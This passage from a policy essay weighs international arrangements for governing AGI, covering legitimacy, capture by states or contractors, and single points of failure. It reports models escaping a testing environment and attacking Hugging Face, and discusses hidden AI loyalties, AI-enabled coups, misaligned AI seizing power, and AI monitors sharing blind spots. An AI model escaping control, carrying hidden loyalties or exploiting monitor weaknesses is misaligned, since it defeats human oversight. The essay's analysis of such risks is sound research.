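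Scher and colleagues could reasonably see the auditing, shared tests and incident reports as the first stage of their plan. But governments have accepted the parts that let development continue and require them to give up the least.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Even if enough governments signed, they might not have the right to impose the arrangement on everyone else. People use "legitimate" in at least three senses: the states bound by an arrangement consent to it, the people it affects have a fair say, or it produces good results. An arrangement can be legitimate in one sense but not another, as when a dictator signs a treaty that his people would reject or a fair vote leads to a disaster.

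| | Consent of states | Fair say for people | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Founders choose to join, but others face the loss of AI trade | The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people | Could act quickly, but might provoke China into racing |
| US–China council | Two governments decide, and others face sanctions if they refuse | The two countries have about 21% of the world's people, and China's cannot vote out their government | Would restrain both leading countries, but either could block an inspection of itself |
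| UN body | Could have the widest consent | Every country could take part, but citizens' votes would count very unequally | Could deadlock or move too slowly |

#### Consent of states

International law sets a minimum standard for consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not agreed to it, and a treaty is void if it was obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force. The law is less clear about economic pressure. A country that gives up frontier AI to keep its access to chips has signed voluntarily in the legal sense, even if it had no realistic alternative.

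Threatening to bomb a data centre in a country that never signed is much harder to justify. The best defence is that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, so a country that builds one is also acting without other countries' consent. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how dangerous the project is, and the attackers would judge that themselves.

A UN body could partly avoid the problem, because UN members have already agreed to obey binding decisions of the Security Council. The council could therefore bind a small country that objected. It could not do the same to the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, because they are among its five permanent members, each of which can veto such a decision.

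#### A fair say for people

We can learn little about what people want by counting the governments that agree. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single company, should determine the pace of AI, and that the United States is particularly well placed to help shape global governance. But the 96% of people who live outside the United States would share the danger without having a vote in its elections.

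Giving every country one vote would not solve this. Forethought points out that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote instead, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly after AGI, for example by creating digital citizens, and take over the project by outvoting everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers fixed voting weights, but concedes that these could become very unfair as populations changed.

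Public support is another possible standard. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe (cited by Scher and colleagues). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human, which has since begun demanding an international agreement to slow AI. These campaigns show that some people want a say, but they don't show what most of the world would choose.

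#### Good results

Most people would probably forgive some unfairness in how an arrangement began if it prevented human extinction, but its founders would be asking for obedience before anyone knew whether it worked. Success would also be hard to prove, because if no catastrophe happened, critics could say the danger had never been real. The arrangement would need other evidence, such as published inspection results that its opponents could check.

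Excluding a country could also make everyone less safe, because countries are more likely to break rules they consider unjust. MacAskill says one disadvantage of the American-led coalition, compared with a UN project, is the risk that China stays out and that this leads to racing or conflict.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought makes the strongest case for leaving most countries out of the project's government. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone, which would leave everyone else with no say. Within a coalition, each member would fear being dominated by the others and so demand safeguards. If one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

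Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents considered government by a strong leader or the armed forces a good system. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%. A global vote might therefore give more power to people willing to accept a dictator than a vote within those countries would.

This is weak evidence for excluding countries. Someone who likes the idea of a strong leader at home would not necessarily want a foreign one controlling superintelligence. Governments would cast the votes, and their interests might differ from their citizens' opinions. The lower figure also weakens the argument, because almost a third of people in the favoured countries hold the view that supposedly makes the others dangerous. MacAskill chose his nine founding countries for their intelligence ties and chip industries, which many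 other democracies lack.

Forethought's most original argument is that a coalition achieves most of the possible gain in the variety of moral views that shape the future. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

A logarithmic scale is a poor way to measure fairness, though it may be a sensible way to measure the variety of views, because the billionth person probably adds fewer new ideas than the tenth. The nine founders have about 760 million people, so more than seven billion would remain outside. Each of those people has as much to lose from a misaligned superintelligence as any American, and would have to accept a ban on building an alternative. The scale counts their exclusion as a gap of one order of magnitude, but that gives them no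 reason to obey the ban.

The coalition could reduce the injustice without giving every country control over its daily work. For example, it could require wider agreement before starting to train superintelligence, the decision that would put outsiders' lives at risk. This would give some protection to people who had no other influence, though each additional government with a veto could use it to demand favours.

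Forethought instead relies partly on replacing the interim treaty later, with help from AGI. Intelsat's members also renegotiated their terms, but they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A successful AGI project would probably increase its leaders' advantage. Countries that accepted a small role at the start, hoping for a better one later, might have nothing left to bargain with.

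### Later generations

None of these arrangements would represent future generations. At about 130 million births a year, the number of people born under a new regime would exceed the number alive at its start after a little over sixty years. Forethought notes that most beings who matter morally are future beings, whom neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent, and argues that adding more countries would therefore gain relatively little. The lack of representation for future beings is also a reason to doubt that people alive today, even if they all agreed, have the authority to make a permanent decision.

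Thomas Jefferson made a similar objection in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that laws should expire after that long. Madison replied that people can consent to an old law by leaving it in place when they could repeal it. A halt that later governments could end would meet Madison's standard, but a ban that AI systems would keep enforcing after a repeal would not, however many people had supported it at first.

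The best reply is that building superintelligence would bind later generations too. If it killed everyone, there would be no later generations, and if a small group used it to take permanent control, later generations would have no more choice than under a permanent ban. A reversible halt at least leaves the decision open, which is a good reason to prefer it while nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

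However, ending the halt later would not help people who had already died of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. The reply also becomes weaker once safe methods exist, because a ban that nobody could lift would then take a real choice away from everyone who came later.

Asking each generation to renew the ban would respect that choice but make permanence unlikely. Even if a vote were held every twenty years and each had a 95% chance of renewing the ban, the ban would have a 77% chance of surviving the first five votes and about an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years.

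## Could a government, a company or a small group capture it?

A right to end the ban would protect later generations only while its enforcers still had to obey a vote to end it. They might stop obeying if they also controlled the world's only advanced AI. This danger is smallest under a halt, which would build nothing new, and greatest under a consortium that goes on to build superintelligence.

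### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's argument starts by assuming that a project has aligned its AGI. An aligned AGI does what somebody wants, so the project has to decide whose wishes count. The obvious answer is to have the AGI follow a constitution, which the project's governing board can amend and interpret in unclear cases. The board would then have final authority over how the project's systems behaved, including any more capable systems they helped build.

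If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, unless someone stopped it in time. The board that governments had set up to oversee a research project would become a world government that nobody had chosen. It might give power back, perhaps by publishing the models' weights or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

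Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve alone. Suppose the project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If methods improve threefold a year, the project's methods are about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If methods improve 100,000-fold in a year, MacAskill's extreme example, the project's are about 316 times as efficient. But if progress at that speed stopped after a month, the total gain would be only 2.6-fold, and the rival might soon catch up. Nobody knows how large an efficiency advantage would give the project military dominance.

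In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes that he now gives more weight to a relatively muted burst of progress, and to companies solving alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both make him more hesitant about an international project. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence for the fast case, but a doubling is still far less than 100,000-fold.

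An exclusive consortium would make extreme concentration of power more likely, because it would ban its rivals. An AI company today has competitors, buys its chips from others and answers to a government that could take it over. Forethought therefore thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government. If one country built AGI alone, others could threaten war or cut off its chip supplies until it shared the model. A consortium would include most of the chip supply chain, and fewer countries could threaten it. Adding members makes it harder for any one of them to take it over from inside, but also leaves fewer outsiders able to stop whoever succeeds.

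### Losing the people who could refuse

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse an order or warn the public. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. If AI systems replace all but 20 of those people, the chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully and frighten them into silence, so the first figure is too low, but the difference between the two cases would still be large.

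Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as human officials can. But copies of one model will usually make the same decision, so anyone who could retrain that model could overcome all their refusals at once, instead of having to win over officials one by one.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a slower version of the same change, which would not require a coup or even a monopoly. He argues that a country's output and military strength may stop depending on its population, which would leave elites with little reason to pay for public education or tolerate democratic institutions. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

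A human coup could also end in an AI takeover. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

### Four routes to capture

The host state could seize the data centres. Under Intelsat for AGI, half of the computing power would be in the United States, which has broken a similar promise before. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War to continue "full cooperation" on atomic energy afterwards, unless both agreed to end it. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. A formal treaty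 would protect the other members somewhat more, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law, which would leave those members with no remedy in American courts.

The president might not need to send soldiers, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and make companies accept government contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that these powers might be enough to create a national AGI project without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute how far they extend.

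A contractor could also take control. The project would hire companies to train its models, and their staff would see each new ability first. Executives could hide test results from the members or keep a copy of the weights. Forethought points out that company boards were not designed or tested for governing political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. A government could normally step in, but only if it noticed in time and didn't already depend on the contractor's AI for its own defence. In the worst case Carvalho explores, the leading companies merge into the security state, so the government and the contractor no longer restrain each other.

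Officials might turn the monitoring system on their rivals. Scher and colleagues concede that even their halt would create tools for authoritarian abuse, because it would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. An official could hide extra flags against rivals among the monitor's ordinary errors, without having to invent a violation. In the earlier example, an AI monitor wrongly flagged about 10,000 lawful computing jobs a year. If companies linked to the political opposition ran 1% of the lawful jobs, they could expect about 100 of those flags. Adding 50 more would raise the opposition's count by half but the total by only 0.5%, too little for anyone to notice. Publishing the flags by owner would expose the pattern if the opposition's jobs were otherwise similar to everyone else's.

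The last route needs the fewest people. Someone with access to the training process could give the AI a hidden loyalty, so that it worked normally for everyone until a crisis and then helped one person or country. If that AI helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid loyalty to any single country or person, but members would still have to detect a loyalty that someone had hidden.

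### What the safeguards would stop

| Safeguard | Host state seizes data centres | Contractor controls the models | Officials misuse monitoring | AI has a hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split weights | Protect stored copies, but not a model that is running | Little help during training | No help | No help |
| Shared kill switches | Help if they survive the seizure | Help if members notice in time | No help | Help only after someone finds it |
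| Supermajorities | Make the seizure a clear breach, but can't stop it | Let members reject a contractor | Help if inspections need wide approval | No help |
| Published specifications | Help if they tell the AI to refuse and nobody retrains it | Show what the AI should do, not what it does | Help if they limit what monitors may look for | Give auditors a standard to test against |
| Independent audits | May reveal preparations | May reveal hidden copies or test results | May reveal political targeting | May find it, given access to the weights and training data |

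The project could protect the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, as Forethought suggests. Engineers would encrypt the weights and choose a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key. Each of the nine founders would get one other point on the polynomial's curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. This protects the weights only while they are encrypted, so a government that seized the building while the model was running might get them without the founders' points. Chips that decrypted the weights only inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would help if the enclosure could withstand a government's attempts to open it.

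Independent audits are the only safeguard on the list that could help against every route, so it matters who the auditors are. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who measure a project's risks from those who manage them. Staff who disagreed with a decision could make a complaint through a formal channel that had to resolve it, and someone else would present it to keep them anonymous. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new training runs. However, she designed these measures for a project run by the US government. A board that gets its authority from Congress can restrain the project's managers, but Congress could abolish it.

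The warning system would also need safeguards against capture. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American network for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. If a host state had that role in an international project, it could suppress a warning about itself, so each founder would need its own connection to the staff.

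### If the United States defected

Suppose the project is close to superintelligence and the US president decides not to share it. The data centres need a weekly signal from at least three of the other eight founders, so any six of them can shut the data centres down by withholding it. Bostrom suggests a similar scheme, in which two-thirds of the key-holders could stop the chips but no single country could.

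In the months before the seizure, the United States acts within the rules. It uses its simple majority to order a larger training run and move the best researchers to American sites. The other members can demand audits and delay chip deliveries, and four founders are enough to block deployment. They have the most bargaining power at this stage, but they have little proof that anything is wrong, and a false accusation could break up the project.

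On the day, federal agents occupy the American data centres just after the weekly signal has arrived. The other founders refuse to send the next one. If the chips themselves check for the signal, they stop working within a week. Even at MacAskill's extreme rate of progress, a week would improve the project's methods by only about 25%, whereas three months would improve them 18-fold. But if the switch is a program on the data centre's servers, or a circuit breaker in the basement, the agents can disable it.

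MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. Under the milder alternative in Forethought's note, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own. This would do little against an American seizure, because if the others destroyed their half, the United States would own every chip that was left. The others would do better to keep their chips running, because any six of them could decrypt the weights without American help if they had kept an encrypted copy outside the United States. That would restore a rough balance, but it would also start a race between two projects close to superintelligence, which is what the consortium was supposed to prevent.

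Over the following months, the founders' options depend on whether the United States obtained a working model. If it didn't, it would have to train a new one, and a run that took three months on all the chips would take about six on half of them. The other founders could offer jobs to the contractor's researchers, impose sanctions and stop selling chipmaking equipment. An equipment embargo would take years to have its full effect because the United States would already have its chips.

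Once the United States had superintelligence, the others could do very little. A military attack would mean war with a nuclear power and would probably fail if Forethought's assumptions about rapid progress are right.

The other founders therefore become less able to respond as the evidence of defection grows. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as defection and how each of them would respond. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends writing detailed plans in advance for stolen weights and internal power grabs. The founders should also rehearse these plans, since a shutdown that needs six governments to agree during a crisis could easily take more than a week.

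### Would power be less concentrated without the regime?

Critics say the halt would enable authoritarianism. Scher and colleagues reply that without it, a handful of people would probably control superintelligence. They add that governments already have many of the powers the halt would use, including surveillance and export controls. To reduce the danger of abuse, they propose defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control of them between countries and making their use transparent.

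Some invented figures show when this reply works. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence that people can control, and a 40% chance that a small group then uses it to take permanent power. The risk of such a takeover is 20%. If a halt cuts the chance of building it to 10%, but its surveillance adds a 5% risk of tyranny, the total falls to 9%. The reply succeeds here because the halt makes a controllable superintelligence much less likely. It would fail if the surveillance added more than 16 percentage points of risk, or if nobody was likely to build a controllable superintelligence even without a halt.

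A consortium that builds superintelligence can't use the same defence. If careful development raised the chance of a controllable superintelligence to 80%, and a small group still had a 40% chance of capturing it, the risk would be 32%, plus the same 5% from surveillance, for a total of 37%. To get back to 20%, the safeguards would have to cut the 40% to about 19%. Protection against capture would matter more as the consortium got better at alignment. The consortium might still be the better choice overall if it greatly reduced the risk of misaligned AI, but its supporters would have to show that the safeguards work.

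The halt might also lead to a consortium, because one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is that a globally monitored development project be created. The forum post *Alignment to evil* objects that governments would set the terms of that project and authoritarians could capture it, so the time gained might end in dystopia. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that leaders could require a solution to the concentration of power before lifting the halt, but those leaders might be the people who would benefit from leaving it unsolved.

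*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is guardedly optimistic about control by a few people, on the grounds that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. Even if that is true of most people, the winner of a struggle to control superintelligence would not be a typical person. If the optimism proved wrong, nobody could remove the ruler.

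### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's main alternative is to keep AGI development in companies but let the whole world invest in them. Under Open Global Investment, private investors, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe development, but would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Companies could put some data centres abroad to make those promises harder to break.

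Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any treaty organisation designed for AGI. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, and the US Constitution requires fair compensation if the government takes their property. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to resist a seizure, and rival countries could share the profits instead of racing or sabotaging each other. The plan also needs no new treaty, so it could start immediately. In reply to comments on a later version, Bostrom adds that a risky project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a government project would need only the government's.

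He also argues that the plan would be fairer than an American national project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90–0.92, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. If Americans had equal shares in a national project and everyone else had none, the figure would be 0.96. But both distributions would be very unequal, and the comparison leaves out a multilateral project, which might be fairer than either.

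Owning most of the shares would not guarantee control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, which the company might give to its founders. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. With those numbers, founders who owned 1% of the company would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. The rest of the world could receive 99% of the profits and still have little say in what the AI did.

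Legal protection is weakest in the emergencies where it would matter most. Bostrom himself cites the property that Japanese Americans lost when the government interned them during the Second World War. Even when courts award compensation, money may be a poor substitute for control. The US army took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, despite a treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign investor who lost a share in controlling superintelligence might also find money inadequate.

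Other critics object that the plan would reward the founders and early investors whose work made AI dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. He also concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, and that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

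The plan's biggest difficulty is deciding how many companies there should be, and Bostrom takes no position on this. If there were several, no single board would control everything, but a company that paused for safety could lose to one that didn't. If there were only one, the government would have to suppress its competitors or merge them into it, which would again create a central project, though one with shareholders. The host state, the company's executives or someone with access to the training process could then capture it in much the same ways as before.

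## Does one central body make a single failure more dangerous?

Even if nobody tried to capture it, a central project could fail by accident, and there might be no other project able to repair the damage. But replacing many projects with one also reduces the number of possible accidents. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous each project is and how much its rivals could help in an emergency.

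### Ten developers or one

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A monopoly is safer only if its own annual risk is below 9.6%. With an annual risk of 3%, three times that of any one developer, it would have a 54% chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe, compared with 13% for the ten developers.

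But real developers use similar methods and data, so one flaw could make all their systems dangerous at once. If half of each developer's risk came from shared flaws, the combined risk would be 5.4% a year. If nine-tenths did, the combined risk would be 1.9%, lower than the monopoly's 3%.

AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures can't go straight into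 the calculation because they don't measure catastrophic failures, but they make full independence hard to believe.

However, rivalry between developers can also be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous danger may not slow a race if everyone would suffer equally from it. In a simplified version of the argument, being first is worth V, and whoever deploys first has a chance p of causing a catastrophe that reduces everyone's payoff by D. A developer that goes first can expect V − pD, and one that waits while its rival goes first can expect −pD. Going first is therefore better by V, however large D is. This assumes that the rival would go ahead anyway and would be no more dangerous. A developer that thought it could make its rival wait, or that its rival was more careful, would have a reason to hold back.

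If racing doubled each developer's risk to 2%, the ten together would have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A monopoly would remove much of the pressure to race, though perhaps less than it seems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside one project can race each other, and that regulation could slow a race between several projects. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible.

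A monopoly might also use its freedom to attempt more dangerous systems. MacAskill's plan, for example, would pay for much larger training runs. If such systems raised its annual risk from 3% to 12%, the monopoly would be more dangerous than the ten independent developers. Aligning the first AGI would not end the danger either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several separate risks, including misuse and a gradual takeover by aligned systems, and some of them could appear long after AGI. A monopoly with three independent risks of 1% each would already have a total risk of about 3%.

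| Case | Risk per year | Chance of getting through 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent developers at 1% each | 9.6% | 13% |
| The same, but half of each developer's risk is shared | 5.4% | 33% |
| The same, but nine-tenths is shared | 1.9% | 68% |
| Ten independent developers whose rivalry doubles each one's risk | 18% | 2% |
| A monopoly at 3% | 3% | 54% |
| A monopoly that attempts more dangerous systems | 12% | 8% |

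The table counts only catastrophes, and rival developers may be able to stop a loss of control from becoming one. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance of losing control of a system, and the other nine contained 70% of such failures, the combined risk of catastrophe would fall to about 3%. A monopoly would carry the same risk if it had a 3% chance of losing control and nobody could contain its failures.

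Outsiders sometimes raise the alarm first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing environment. Companies like Hugging Face could still exist under a monopoly, but they would have to defend themselves with AI that fell further and further behind the project's.

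### One builder, several checkers

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons for AI from earlier international institutions. It finds that a central body can have more authority and avoid duplication. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Where responsibility was scattered, treaties sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging the use of HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

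Central bodies are also slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. The features that keep a central institution stable may also stop it from adapting, which could cause it to collapse. If it survives but doesn't work, it can block a better alternative. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be beneficial if well designed, but worse than none if badly designed.

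They also note that a system of many institutions fails only if all of them fail at once. This is true of institutions that inspect AI. If three inspectorates each miss 10% of violations independently, only one violation in a thousand gets past all three. But if three institutions build AI, a mistake by any one of them may be enough for a catastrophe. The argument for a monopoly on building AI therefore doesn't extend to inspecting it.

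Extra inspectors help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once. A central project could have at least five weak points of this kind.

| Failure | What might detect it | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The only project builds a misaligned system | Internal tests, staff warnings and outside auditors | The founders, if their kill switches still work, and outsiders with older AI |
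| A thief gets the signing key for all chips | Unexpected rule files, or chips running the wrong rules | The other key-holders, if the chips still obey them |
| All the AI monitors share a flaw | Planted violations, consistency tests and random human inspections | Human inspectors |
| A thief copies the only store of model weights | Network monitoring, intelligence work or the thief's use of the model | The project and its members, who can't recall the copy |
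| The governing board deadlocks | A missed deadline | Staff, within whatever powers they already have |

### A misaligned system with no rivals

The first of these would be the worst. The project's safety researchers might notice warning signs, but they would work for the same organisation and might share its assumptions. If nine rival teams each had an independent 20% chance of noticing a flaw the builder had missed, the chance that at least one noticed it would be 87%. If their blind spots overlapped so much that they were only as effective as two independent teams, the chance would be 36%. Under a monopoly, it might be close to zero, because nobody outside would have a similar system to study. Forethought argues that fewer outsiders would also have the skill and motive to expose deliberate wrongdoing.

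If the system escaped, rivals' systems might help to contain it, but only if they were aligned. The evidence of shared mistakes is a reason to doubt that they would be. A monopoly would at least prevent a rival from repeating the same error soon afterwards.

### A stolen key

Anyone who stole the only signing key could tell every chip to ignore the training limit. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose requiring several major states or blocs to sign each change in the rules, so one stolen key would not be enough. If they all used the same signing equipment, a flaw in it could still expose every key.

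They suggest keeping each key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs. If a thief copied the key and forged a file, the forgery might have the same number as a genuine file, and anyone who compared the two would discover the theft. Replacing the stolen key would be harder. Chips that accept a new key by software update might also accept one from the thief, and without such updates technicians would have to replace the security processor in every chip.

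### Monitors with the same blind spot

A shared flaw can undo most of the benefit of a vote, as the earlier example of five AI judges showed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their nine votes carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel did no better than its best member, except by a negligible margin on one of the three datasets. Human annotators were more independent, scoring 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure, although a human majority also decided which answers were right.

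Choosing monitors from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how often two models will both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors missed 10% and 5% of violations, both would miss the same 0.5% of violations if their errors were independent, and the same 5% if their errors overlapped completely. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using one method of reading the models' internal activity, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. With those correlations, both monitors would miss 2.9% of violations if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families. Mixing families would therefore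 help a little, but the shared misses would still be more than four times as frequent as with independent errors. In the actual tests, mixing families slightly reduced shared errors with this method and slightly increased them with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Inspectors could ask each monitor whether a training run was above the limit and, separately, whether it was at or below it. A monitor that said yes to both would be wrong about one. If two monitors did so, inspectors would know they shared an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't catch a monitor whose two answers are wrong but consistent.

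### Stolen weights

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. Forethought expects its model weights to be harder to steal but also more tempting to thieves, and doesn't know which effect would be larger. A very large project could have more staff and buildings for spies to target than several small ones combined.

A thief who robbed one of ten similar developers would get something the other nine already had, but a thief who robbed the monopoly would end it, and might be less careful with the stolen model than the project was. Members could try to deny the thief enough chips to run the model, which is easier if the model is large.

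### A deadlocked board

A deadlock is easy to detect, but its effect depends on what happens by default. It stops a training run that needs approval, but lets a run continue if the board must agree to stop it. MacAskill prefers a coalition to a UN project partly because the Security Council is prone to stalemate, but the coalition's nine founders could disagree too.

Chip rules make the choice harder. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if the states hadn't agreed on a replacement. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the old rules. But states that had agreed to stricter rules could then secretly extend the looser ones for some of their own data centres. Aarne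 and Petrie suggest that chips might instead fall back to basic rules that allowed ordinary uses but not frontier research, though they think this would be very difficult to build into early versions.

### What the remedies would cost

Under MAGIC's fallback plan, up to nine laboratories could examine one another's work, but secrets could leak from any of them. If each of nine laboratories had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak per year, the chance of at least one such leak would be 8.6% per year. If all nine trained frontier systems, the risk of accidents would add up in the same way, and most of the benefit of the monopoly would disappear. Dividing the chips equally would also lengthen a three-month training run to more than two years. It would be safer for one laboratory to train each new system while the others looked for faults in it, though this would mean giving all of them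 access to the project's most dangerous secrets.

Several independent monitors would need access to the same confidential records, and each country would have to check every model for hidden instructions. Using several monitors would also slow down lawful work. If any of three monitors could flag a job, and each wrongly flagged 1% of lawful jobs, a million lawful jobs a year could produce almost 30,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 under a single monitor.

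Separate chip authorities could each supply a security processor. In one version Aarne and Petrie describe, two rival blocs would each make one, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to break the rules. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which seems affordable. But a fault in either processor would stop the chip, and both processors would still need an enclosure that the two blocs trusted.

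Requiring more signatures would also slow down any tightening of the rules. If each authority had an independent 90% chance of approving an urgent change within a month, the chance that all of them approved it in that time would be 73% with three authorities and 39% with nine. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every authority has to agree, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are.

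Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways for a single project to catch more of its own mistakes. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The request would go to one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume.

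The board would also have to approve each new stage by a supermajority: before training began, after its first phase, before staff used the model, and before the model gained access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. A deadlock would therefore stop the project, which is the safer default.

These measures would sacrifice less secrecy than a network of laboratories, because most of the checking would happen inside the project. The emergency stops need not waste much time either. If 1,000 staff each stopped a run by mistake once in ten years, and each stop lasted an hour, the project would lose about four days a year. A saboteur could cause more trouble, but would soon need a senior colleague's support.

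The demand for evidence would slow the project far more. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so following the rules would delay AGI until researchers made a breakthrough. She would also limit how much AI could speed up the project's research, because work that went 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She accepts these delays even for a national project with foreign rivals. An exclusive consortium could tolerate them more easily, but only until its members suspected that someone outside was catching up.

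## Can it resist erosion and still be corrected?

The founders of a permanent regime will probably make some mistakes, perhaps by banning too much research, setting a threshold in the wrong place or giving a veto to the wrong government. A procedure that lets their successors correct a bad rule also lets them abandon a good one. In March 1933, for example, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote reached the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, but only after the Nazis had arrested or driven out many of their opponents.

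### A closed regime and an open one

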